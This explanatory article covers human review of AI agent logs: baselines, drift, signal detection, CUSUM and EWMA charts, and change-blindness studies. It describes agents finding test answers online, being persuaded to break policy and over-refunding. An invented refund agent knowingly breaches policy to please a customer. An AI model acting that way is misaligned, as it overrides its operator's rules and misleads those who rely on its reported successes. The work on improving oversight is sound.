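# Human review of AI behaviour logs: comparing with baselines and missing gradual change

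## AI behaviour logs, baselines and the three things that can change

Human review of AI behaviour logs is a form of oversight in which people read stored records of what an AI system did and judge whether its behaviour has changed. Much of the interest in it concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and use software tools. Operators keep monitoring agents after release because earlier tests cover only part of what an agent meets in use, and the same agent can respond differently to the same request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on this monitoring in 2025. The report that followed, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists setting performance baselines as a gap in current practice and detecting drift, meaning change over time, as a barrier.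 Slow change makes both problems worse because each week can look the same as the week before.

### What a log contains

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" to mean any record that arises from the use of an AI system. A log can include inputs (user messages, instructions), outputs (replies, written reasoning, requests to use a tool), what the tools returned, and metadata such as times and error codes. Few logs include all of these. Some models and set-ups give no access to the written reasoning, and participants in the NIST workshops said it is hard to collect logs from a system whose parts run in many places.

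In an invented example, an online furniture shop has an agent that answers refund requests. The shop's written policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery and sends later requests to a human supervisor. A customer writes that her $180 lamp has stopped working. The log records her message, the agent's query to the order database and the reply that the lamp was delivered 34 days ago. It then records the agent's reasoning, in which the agent notes that the order is too old, that the customer sounds upset and that an exception would settle the matter. The agent calls the payment tool, the tool confirms $180, and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way. She rates the conversation five out of five.

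This session counts as a success on the shop's dashboard. Anyone who reads the log can see that the agent checked the delivery date and then issued the refund anyway, in breach of policy. An agent that never checked the date would have produced the same refund and rating, but the shop would have a different fault to fix.

### Why outcome scores do not replace reading

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a pass or a fail misled the people who relied on it. Some agents passed because they had found the test answers online, and others failed because a tool was missing. Some refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

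Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent works an airline's service desk, talks to a simulated customer and must follow a policy document. They examined logs from 13 models and scored each model by the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. Starting from tasks that almost every agent failed, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, and without those tasks the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise comes from the method, since dropping tasks that agents fail raises any average, so the justification for dropping them is the manual check of each one. On the remaining tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. This difference is more useful for oversight than the rise in the average score.

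Scores can also err in the other direction. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy, solved the customer's problem and failed the test. A person can tell only from the transcript whether the agent or the grader made the mistake. The paper also distinguishes the final state of the world (whether a booking exists) from the agent's claim that it made one.

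Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to reading logs. They argue that better tests would not make it unnecessary, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. They also argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, because a test exists to predict later behaviour and a success by shortcut may not be repeated if conditions change slightly. The practical objection is harder to dismiss. Long logs lead evaluators to use an AI judge, a language model that scores or flags another model's outputs, and somebody then has to check the judge, which takes more work. They reply that spotting one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but they have not measured it, and some of them work at organisations that make log-analysis tools.

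### Fixed baselines, rolling baselines and written specifications

A baseline is the earlier record or rate that a reviewer compares current behaviour with. Suppose 2% of the furniture shop's sessions in March end in a late refund that no supervisor approved, and this share rises by half a percentage point a month, reaching 8% the following March.

If the shop kept the first March as a fixed baseline, the comparison a year later shows a fourfold rise. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, uses this type of reference, a static set from before the drift, and notes that any movement in the result then comes from the current data alone. However, anything already wrong in March counts as normal, so the comparison never flags the original 2%. The baseline also goes out of date as the shop adds products, gives the agent a new tool or opens in another country.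 After a while, much of the difference from the old March has nothing to do with faults.

A rolling baseline uses the most recent period for comparison, so it keeps up with such things, but it also absorbs gradual changes in the agent's behaviour. In the final month the reviewer compares 8% with 7.5%. In a sample of 400 sessions, chance alone easily moves a rate of that size by a percentage point, so no month in the year looks unusual. A sudden jump shows up only once, because it is part of the baseline by the next comparison.

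*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service at the retailer Target that uses a longer comparison period. An AI judge scores samples of search results and recommendations. The service compares each run with the past 7 days to catch abrupt changes, and the 7-day average with a 30-day average to catch gradual ones. This should detect a decline over a few weeks. But both windows move forward over time, so with a change as slow as the refund agent's half-point a month, the two averages would differ by only a fraction of a point.

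The shop's refund policy is a written specification, so it can serve as a baseline without past data. The lamp refund breaches it in any month, and so do the 2% that the fixed baseline treated as normal. The policy does not cover matters its writers did not think of. If the agent gradually stops asking customers what went wrong before it pays, it breaks no rule, and only a comparison with older logs would reveal the change. People can also disagree about what a specification requires. In nine of the 25 faulty airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that the test's answer key conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow.

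### Abrupt and gradual change

Behaviour changes abruptly when it switches at one moment, for instance on the day the shop installs a new model. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines a drift as gradual if behaviour never changes by more than a maximum difference, μ, within a period, ν. For log review, a sensible μ is the ordinary variation between one review period and the next, so that each step of a gradual change is too small to stand out from that variation.

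Such a change can take two forms. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call it incremental drift when the behaviour itself shifts smoothly. For example, every message from the refund agent might become slightly more apologetic over time, with no single log looking wrong. They reserve "gradual" for a period in which old and new behaviour alternate and the new becomes more common. The late refunds are gradual in this sense, since at first one session in 50 contains one, a year later about one in 12 does, and the rest look as they always did. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), people or programs watching a stream can easily mistake the early cases of an alternating change for random noise, while they can notice a smooth shift only over a longer period.

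Hinder and colleagues also describe drift in which an earlier state returns, as with the seasons. Every year, a shop that compares January with December will find more late return requests in January, because people bring back presents bought weeks before. Comparing January with the previous January would remove that effect.

### The system, the mix and the yardstick

The January returns reflect a change in the customers, while the agent stayed the same. Hinder and colleagues trace drift in any monitored data to the process being observed, its environment or the sensors. In log review, these correspond to the AI system, the mix of tasks and users, and the human reviewer or AI judge who decides what counts as a problem. A change in any of them can raise or lower the number of flagged logs.

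The system changes when its operator replaces the model, edits its instructions or connects a new tool. A change in the mix of requests can look very similar in the logs. Suppose that in March one refund request in five arrives after the 30-day limit and the agent wrongly grants a tenth of those, which gives the 2% rate of late refunds. If late requests double to two in five, that rate doubles to 4%, although the agent treats each kind of request exactly as before. A reviewer who looks only at late requests would see a steady 10%. The agent's behaviour may also change the mix, because customers who hear that sad stories get results will tell more of them. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document such changes in users' behaviour, and Rao and colleagues list the limited understanding of how users interact with these systems as one of the gaps.

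The standard used to judge behaviour can also change. Human reviewers can become harsher or more lenient over time, which researchers call rater drift, and two reviewers can differ even on the same day. When two experts labelled 498 product recommendations for Nesen and colleagues using the same rules, they disagreed on about one in seven. AI judges can shift much further, and all at once. Nesen and colleagues tuned the judging instructions for OpenAI's o3 model, then gave the same wording to two other models. On the same 421 human-labelled recommendations, GPT-5's score for telling bad ones from good fell from 0.836 to 0.528, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.856 to 0.668, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole judging set-up again whenever its model changes.

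A measure can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Dubois and colleagues searched logs of hacking exercises for refusals, using keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous". They then read the logs and found that models worded their refusals in different ways, especially across model generations. A keyword count could therefore drop when a new model arrives, even if it refuses as often as the old one.

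Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether an AI judge or the system it scores has changed. The current judge periodically rescores an anchor set, a frozen collection of items with human labels. Changes to the product can't alter these items, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. The method identified an unannounced switch between two Gemini models as a change of judge in all 60 runs. It can miss a change in the system, however, because when live scores and anchor scores both trigger an alarm within a set interval, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge without checking whether the system changed too.

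A short formula puts the three sources side by side. Sort the sessions into types k, such as late and punctual requests. Let wₖ be the share of sessions of each type, pₖ the share of those in which the agent does something wrong, H the share of problem logs that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound logs that the reviewer flags by mistake. If H and F are the same for every type, then

flag rate = Σₖ wₖ [pₖH + (1 − pₖ)F]

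A change in the system alters pₖ, a change in the mix alters wₖ, and a change in the yardstick alters H or F. The flag rate combines all of these, so a reviewer who tracks only that rate can't tell which one changed.

### Signal detection theory

H and F are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for simple decisions about whether a signal is present. As *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the theory, each item gives the observer some amount of evidence. Items with a signal tend to give more evidence than items without one, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions. It describes how well the observer can tell the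 two kinds of item apart, regardless of how readily they report a signal.

*The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* uses the standard formulas, in which z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has z-values of 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is 0.22. The table compares this reviewer with two others whose hit rate has dropped to 60%. The last column applies the rates to 1,000 of the refund agent's logs from the first March, 20 of which contain a problem.

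| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 114 |
| With a stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.81 | 41 |
| With lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.51 | 110 |

Both later reviewers miss eight problem logs out of 20 where the first missed four. The one with the stricter criterion can still tell good from bad as well as ever but wants more evidence before flagging, which in practice makes for a more lenient review. New instructions might put that right. The reviewer whose d′ has fallen to 1.5 really does see less, and an instruction to flag more readily would bring back the hits only with a crowd of false alarms. (In that row c rises although the false-alarm rate is steady, because the formula measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two distributions, and the midpoint has shifted.)

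The number of flags is a poor guide to these changes. The loss of sensitivity barely affects it. Suppose that over the year the number of logs containing a problem quadruples to 80 in 1,000, while the reviewer's criterion becomes stricter. The reviewer now flags 48 of the bad logs and about 28 sound ones. That makes 76 flags in all, a third fewer than the 114 at the start.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections of rare targets as a monitoring task goes on. Skinner and Giesbrecht object that researchers have often measured it by the hit rate alone, which cannot separate a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. They also warn that if false alarms are close to zero from the start, as they may be with careful reviewers, they have no room to fall, and a stricter criterion then looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

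The theory applies imperfectly to log review, because a log may run to hundreds of steps and offer several kinds of evidence, whereas a laboratory signal is brief and simple. The calculations still work if each review ends in a flag or no flag and someone knows which logs contained a problem. In live work nobody knows this about the unflagged logs, so an operator has to plant known cases or arrange a second, independent reading. Known problem cases are usually few, which makes the estimates rough. With 20 such cases, the difference between an 80% and a 60% hit rate is only four logs.

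## The statistics of detecting a slow change from samples of logs

Suppose the furniture shop's reviewers read 200 randomly chosen logs a week. In week 0 the refund agent makes an unapproved late refund in 2% of sessions, and this share rises evenly to 4% in week 20. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewers catch every such refund and never flag a log without one. The doubling is still hard to see, because a week's sample contains about four late refunds at the start and eight at the end, and chance moves such counts by two or three.

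### Comparing two periods

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate. For the difference between two samples of n logs each, with true rates p₀ and p₁, it is

SE = √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

With 200 logs a week and rates near 2%, the standard error of the difference between two weekly rates is about 1.4 percentage points. If the true rate rises by 0.1 points a week, a reviewer who uses the previous week as a rolling baseline is looking for a change one-fourteenth that size. Waiting doesn't help, because each week is compared only with the week before.

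A fixed baseline from week 0 does better, but is still unlikely to reveal the change by week 20. The expected difference is then 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a z of about 1.2, below the 1.96 required by the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. A team that compared only these two weeks would have about a one-in-five chance of a significant result.

The number of logs needed in each period is

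n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ sets how often the test gives a false alarm, and z₂ sets its power, the chance of detecting a real change. For a two-sided 5% level and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so

n = 2.8² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The formula divides by the squared difference, so small changes require large samples. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the shop would need about 3,800 logs per period.

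Reading 1,140 logs at 200 a week takes nearly six weeks, and the rate being measured keeps rising in the meantime. The first six weeks average 2.25% and the last six 3.75%, a difference of only 1.5 points, so the pooled comparison has just under 60% power. Fitting a straight line through all 21 weekly rates uses every log and raises the power to about 63%. A long record from before the change began would help more. If it established the 2% starting rate almost exactly, about 480 logs from the period at 4% would be enough.

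All these figures are valid only if the sampled logs are independent. Logs often come in clusters, for instance when one angry customer opens several sessions. If the 200 logs came from 50 customers with four sessions each, and sessions from the same customer had a correlation of 0.2, they would give only as much information as 125 independent logs.

### Checking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A reviewer who runs 20 independent tests, one a week, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) objects to rolling-window tests in general for this reason. The theory behind these tests assumes a sample size chosen before seeing any data, so their error rates do not hold when people keep checking.

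Li ran a rolling z-test on streams of AI-judge scores that had not drifted, and it gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks without any drift. With batches of fewer than 200 items, the population stability index, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, raised an alarm nearly every day. Another detector in the comparison gave few false alarms at a batch size of 200, but it almost never detected a strong drift.

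One remedy is to make each test stricter. If the shop divides its 5% allowance for false alarms over 20 weekly checks, the sample it needs rises from 1,140 to about 2,170 logs per period. Another is to use a method designed for continuous checking. Li's detector keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change. If nothing changes, the probability that this measure ever passes the alarm limit stays below a chosen value, however long the monitoring lasts. In a comparison that Li also designed, the detector gave a false alarm on 3% of the unchanged streams and caught between 83% and 100% of the drifts, which were changes in an AI judge.

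### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), an older method for the same problem, keeps a running total of small deviations from a fixed baseline, so evidence from one week carries over to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed language models as a problem of this kind, in which the operator wants to detect a real change quickly and have few false alarms before it.

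For yes/no data, where a reviewer either flags a log or doesn't, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a baseline rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that would be worth detecting. For the shop these are 2% and 4%. Start the total at zero.
2. For each flagged log, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 0.693.
3. For each unflagged log, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). This is a negative number, −0.0206.
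4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit h.

Each score is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at a 4% rate and its probability at 2%. A flagged log is twice as probable at the higher rate and an unflagged one is slightly less probable, so it takes about 34 unflagged logs to cancel one flag. A week with four flags lowers the total by 1.27, unless the total reaches the floor first, and a week with eight raises it by 1.59. In the example, the total begins to climb on average only when the true rate passes the break-even rate of about 2.9%, in week 9.

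The floor at zero stops a long good period from building up credit that would hide a later bad one. In *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared the CUSUM with a popular chart that has no floor. In one simulation, with a normal death rate of 10%, six patients in a row died just before the hundredth operation. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was past its limit in every run, while the other chart was past its limit in 32%.

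### False alarms against delay

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Statisticians measure both by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while the rate is at its baseline and short once the rate has risen. Steiner and Woodall chose limits that gave roughly 1,300 patients between false alarms. The limit was 2.9 for a death rate of 5% and 1.7 for a rate of 1%. When the true death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, 32% of their charts were above the limit after 200 patients.

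At 200 logs a week, a false alarm every 1,300 logs would mean one every six or seven weeks, which is probably more often than a review team would put up with. The table gives the shop's options. Its second and third columns come from a standard approximation that also reproduces Steiner and Woodall's figure of 1,300 patients. The last column assumes that flags arrive exactly at the expected rate, but chance clusters of flags would usually trigger the alarm sooner.

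| Limit h | Logs between false alarms | Logs to an alarm after a sudden jump to 4% | Week in which the slow rise reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 (17 weeks) | 290 | 15 |
| 4 | 10,000 (50 weeks) | 410 | 16 |
| 5 | 28,000 (2.7 years) | 530 | 17 |

Each extra unit on the limit roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds about 120 logs of delay, so a limit of 4 or 5 looks sensible here. The trade-off can be worse on real data. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing for clinical risk models, doubled the limit of a CUSUM and cut false alarms from one every 10 monitoring windows to one every 52. The average delay also doubled, so a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm, up from 1,800. The paper recommends no default limit, because the right one depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept and on data from the operator's own population.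 *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes simulating the chart for each hospital's volume and mix of patients, then setting the limit from a chosen false-alarm probability. A log-review team could do the same with its own baseline rate and weekly sample.

The CUSUM also needs the right baseline. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated yes/no streams in which the rate rose from 10% to 20%. A CUSUM designed for those rates took 44 observations on average to raise an alarm. One designed for a rise from 20% to 30% took 497, about as long as its usual gap between false alarms, because its baseline was already 20%. The shop therefore can't take its baseline from a single week, because four flags in 200 logs are compatible with any true rate between about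 0.5% and 5%, a wider range than the change it wants to detect.

Ross and colleagues' own method needs no baseline. It splits the record at every possible point, compares the two sides and looks for the largest difference. When the rise came after 300 observations, the method took 56 observations to detect it, almost as fast as the perfectly informed CUSUM. It took 163 when the rise came after only 50. The method still needs a stable stretch at the start, and there isn't one if an agent drifts from its first day.

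### Single-period charts and weighted averages

The simplest chart judges each period alone and raises an alarm when one rate passes a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lies between this and the CUSUM. With xₜ as the rate in week t, the plotted value is

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the latest week counts for 20% of the average, the week before for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on. The chart starts at the baseline and its alarm limits stay around that baseline, so the drifted rate doesn't become the new normal, as it would with a rolling baseline.

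The next table, from a textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of measurements before an alarm when there is a lasting shift in the process.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-period chart | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
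| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Charts that combine data from successive periods, such as the CUSUM and EWMA, detect small shifts about four times as fast as a single-period chart, which is slightly quicker for large shifts. The textbook's figures are for continuous measurements with a bell-shaped distribution. Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison on yes/no data in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*. They simulated a urology practice with 26 patients a quarter, where the share of patients given unnecessary bone scan orders rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. With all the charts set to the same false-alarm rate, the single-period chart took 23.0 quarters to signal, a CUSUM with one score per patient took 6.7 and the EWMA took 5.5. They judged the CUSUM harder to interpret because its total has no direct relation to the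 rate, whereas an EWMA can be read as a rate.

The gap would be narrower at the furniture shop. A single-week chart with a limit three standard deviations above 2% raises an alarm at 10 or more flags in 200 logs. It gives a false alarm about once in 134 weeks, which is close to the rate for the CUSUM with a limit of 5. After a lasting rise to 3%, the single-week chart takes about 12 weeks on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM takes about eight. After a rise to 4%, they take 3.6 and 2.7 weeks. Counts of rare events are skewed and spread out further as the rate rises, so single high weeks are more common than you would expect from the textbook's figures. With the textbook's settings, the EWMA would be expected to pass its limit of just under 3% in week 14 of the slow rise. At this sample size, comparing the present with a fixed and well-measured 2%, as all three charts do, matters more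 than which chart is used.

### A test on language-model dialogues

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such detectors give early warning when a language model's work gets worse. He built dialogues of 100 turns in which a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and a program calculated the correct answer at every turn. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) went through 30 dialogues each. In 18 of these, the questions became harder on a schedule. The other 12 stayed at the same difficulty, to measure false alarms.

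When the models worked from the full conversation, they answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly but only about 10% of those after the twentieth, even in dialogues that never became harder. No stable period existed for setting a baseline. Measures that don't require a correct answer could not replace accuracy. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor set to detect a fall in similarity would not have raised an alert.

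Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn instead of the conversation, which left only the scheduled changes to detect. He tuned detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on recent accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning signalled in 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but also in 6 of the 12 unchanged dialogues for Llama and 3 for Gemma. A later version of the CUSUM, which used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline, caught 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini without a false alarm. With the same limits, it caught 14 for Llama but raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged dialogues.

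Small samples were part of the problem. Şenol derives a formula for the smallest drop that a simple threshold on average accuracy can reliably detect, similar to the one for n above but with a known baseline. With a starting accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, that drop is 0.24 for one dialogue and 0.10 for six pooled dialogues. Allowing for repeated checks raises these to 0.38 and 0.15. The scheduled drops were between 0.1 and 0.3. When simulated on a single dialogue, the actual detectors found only drops of about 0.5.

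The drift in these experiments happened within single conversations, over 100 turns, so they give little evidence of how fast a CUSUM would find a change over 20 weeks. The models were also far from the strongest available. It still matters for log review that the tuned rules failed to transfer, because an operator who replaces its model would have to set its alarm limits again on logs from the new one. Checking those limits also takes data. Şenol points out that a detector that raises no alarms on 12 unchanged streams could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

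### Comparing versions on the same requests

When a change comes from updates to the system, an operator can avoid much of the sampling noise by giving the old and new versions the same requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for this, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, declining it, passing it to a person or authorising an action. The operator estimates D on a fixed set of test requests. Abbas and colleagues ran no experiment, but the statistical gain can be calculated. Suppose an update makes the refund agent wrongly pay on a further 2% of requests and corrects none of its old mistakes. On 300 requests, about six outcomes would change, all in the same direction, which is significant at the 5% level. Two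 separate samples would need 1,140 logs each to detect the same change. D also picks up changes that cancel out in the overall rate, such as more errors on one type of request and fewer on another.

Abbas and colleagues name two limits. A change of outcome may be an improvement, so somebody has to inspect the affected requests. And D misses any change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. The method has other limits too. An agent that answers the same request differently from one run to the next gives a D above zero without any update, so the operator should first run the old version against itself. Comparing only consecutive versions also has the weakness of a rolling baseline. If 20 updates each shift 0.1% of requests, a set of 300 requests will usually show no difference at a given step. Also comparing every later version with the first would solve this for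 as long as the first can still run. Replayed requests can't reveal a change in what customers ask for.

### How reviewer error hides a rise

Real reviewers miss some problems and flag some logs that have none. By the earlier formula for the flag rate, a rise in the true rate from p₀ to p₁ raises the flagged share by only (p₁ − p₀)(H − F), where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the doubling from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 11.4% to 12.8%. Detecting it takes about 8,500 logs per period instead of the 1,140 needed with a perfect reviewer. Most of the extra reading is due to the false alarms, since 1,430 logs would be enough with the same hit rate and no false alarms.

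Those calculations hold the reviewers' error rates constant. If the hit rate falls while late refunds become more common, the share of logs flagged can stay almost flat. Suppose there are no false alarms, and the hit rate falls from 80% to 40% over the 20 weeks, perhaps because the reviewers tire of the work. In week 0 they flag 80% of 2%, or 1.6% of logs. In week 20 they flag 40% of 4%, which is also 1.6%. If both changes are linear, the flagged share peaks at 1.8% in between. A fixed baseline, a larger sample or a CUSUM doesn't help, because they all use the same flags. Meanwhile, the late refunds that reviewers miss grow sixfold, from 0.4% of sessions to 2.4%.

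The flagged share can also rise when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate stays at 2% and better training raises reviewers' hit rate from 40% to 80%, the flagged share doubles.

An operator who knows H and F for the period can recover the true rate from the flagged share f:

p = (f − F) / (H − F)

Both rates have to come from that same period, so the operator must keep planting known problems. By the sample-size formula, about 20 planted problems in each period are enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 in each period, which is more than the shop's reviewers read in a week.

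## Experiments on whether people notice gradual change

The calculations so far assume that somebody counts flags and compares the counts, but reviewers also judge by impression. Someone at the furniture shop who has read refund logs since March may feel in September that the agent behaves much as it always did, with their own memory as the baseline. Psychologists have studied how well people notice slow changes without a written record, mostly by showing them pictures.

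### Colour changes over 16 seconds

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. In the classic experiments, the change coincides with a blink or a brief blank screen, which masks the sudden movement that would otherwise draw attention. Slow change blindness occurs without an interruption, because the change is too gradual to draw attention.

In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues made 20-second videos from cartoon scenes. In each one, a large central area, such as a car or a floor, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. One to three other items changed within a second (a window appeared, for example). These quick changes let the researchers ask viewers what had changed without hinting that anything had changed slowly. They told viewers to look for changes,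 then asked them to describe any they had noticed. Any mention of a change in the fading area counted as a detection, even if the viewer didn't mention colour.

In the first experiment, 923 people watched one video each. They reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. Almost everyone missed a fade from yellow to orange, while about a quarter noticed one from blue to yellow. Three of the yellow-to-orange videos had 50 viewers in total, all of whom missed the change. When another 32 people saw the same colour change happen quickly, nearly 80% reported it, so the two colours were not hard to tell apart.

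The next experiment used videos whose slow change nobody had noticed. One group of 82 people watched five videos each and detected 3 of 410 slow changes, or 0.7%. A second group of 50 had to look at a mark in the centre of the picture at the start and end of each video, which kept their eyes near the changing area. They detected 1 of 250. Both groups reported more than half of the quick changes, so they were paying attention. Frey and colleagues then removed the quick changes in case these had distracted people, and 58 new viewers detected 4 of 174 slow changes, or 2.3%. These rates are low partly because the researchers had picked the videos that hid the change best, so the 12% from the first experiment is a fairer guide to slow colour changes in general.

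None of the eight people who detected a slow change in these later experiments detected a second one. However, Frey and colleagues cite a study by David and colleagues (2006) of gradual changes to faces and clothing, in which detection improved in later trials. The viewers of the colour videos never learned that a change could be slow. A reviewer reading logs to find drift does know this, which ought to help, but the experiments didn't measure by how much.

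### What viewers remember of the earlier colour

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, used the same kind of video to examine what viewers still remember after the change ends. After 100 practice trials with other pictures, each participant watched a single video. A cover then hid the changed area, and a recorded word named the item being tested. When the picture came back, the viewer had to say whether the item's colour matched its colour just before the cover appeared.

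The cover was either plain grey or a busy cartoon. The grey one left intact the brief visual memory that follows any image. The cartoon disrupted this memory, so viewers had to rely on memory that lasted longer.

In the first experiment, 205 people saw either the starting colour or the final colour. After the grey cover, viewers accepted the final colour significantly more often than the starting colour. After the cartoon, they accepted each about half the time. That could have been guesswork, so the researchers showed another 58 people a very different colour, such as blue after a fade from yellow to orange. Viewers accepted it much less often, so they had remembered something about the colour.

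In the second experiment, with 417 people, the cover hid the whole picture so that it would not point to the changed area. Viewers also answered a direct question about whether they had noticed any changes. Seven people reported the slow change and seven more gave ambiguous answers. The other 96.6% missed it, although the matching task had just drawn their attention to the item that had changed. The pattern of matches looked the same as before, but the difference between the two covers was not statistically significant.

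Another 126 people saw the colour from the middle of the fade. After the cartoon cover, they accepted it at least as often as other viewers had accepted the starting and final colours. If viewers had remembered the starting and final colours separately, the halfway colour should have matched neither well. It seems more likely that they kept one rough impression that fitted the whole range.

In the third experiment, 308 people watched videos in which the large area did not change colour. They then saw either the true colour or a similar one that had never appeared. After the grey cover, viewers accepted the true colour far more often than the similar one, but after the cartoon there was no significant difference. This is the most worrying result for log review, because viewers relying on longer-lasting memory didn't distinguish the true colour from a similar one.

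Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers have a precise memory of the recent past, which fades quickly, and a stable memory that is too coarse to distinguish one stage of the change from another. Comparing the two would therefore not necessarily reveal the change. The data allow only a rough estimate of how coarse the stable memory is, because each participant gave one answer and, in the first experiment, only about 50 people saw each combination of cover and colour. With groups of that size, a true difference of 15 percentage points would be easy to miss. But after the cartoon cover, the results for the starting and final colours were almost the same in both the first and second experiments, so a large difference is unlikely.

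### When memory follows the change

Hollingworth and Henderson published an experiment in 2004 in which the viewpoint of a scene rotated little by little. According to Frey and colleagues, viewers did not notice the rotation, but they did notice when the picture went back to the starting view. This suggests that their memory of the scene had shifted along with the picture, because otherwise the starting view should have looked familiar.

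This is called implicit updating. Each small difference enters memory without the viewer noticing, and the next comparison starts from there, much like a rolling baseline. The results after the grey cover fit this account, because viewers' recent memory matched the final colour better than the starting one. But that memory doesn't seem to hold only the last moment, because viewers accepted the halfway colour as readily as the final one.

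Researchers disagree about whether people remember anything of the earlier stages of a gradual change. Laloyaux and colleagues (2008) showed people slow changes in facial expression and found that their memory at the end combined recent and earlier stages. Frey and colleagues found no clear trace of the earlier stages. After the cartoon cover, their viewers accepted the starting colour about as often when the video had never shown it as when the video had begun with it. Frey and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to method. Viewers in the older study chose the best match from several faces and rated their confidence, which may rely more on memory for meaning than on memory for appearance. If so, the older study may be the better guide to log review, because a reader usually remembers what an agent did better than how the text looked.

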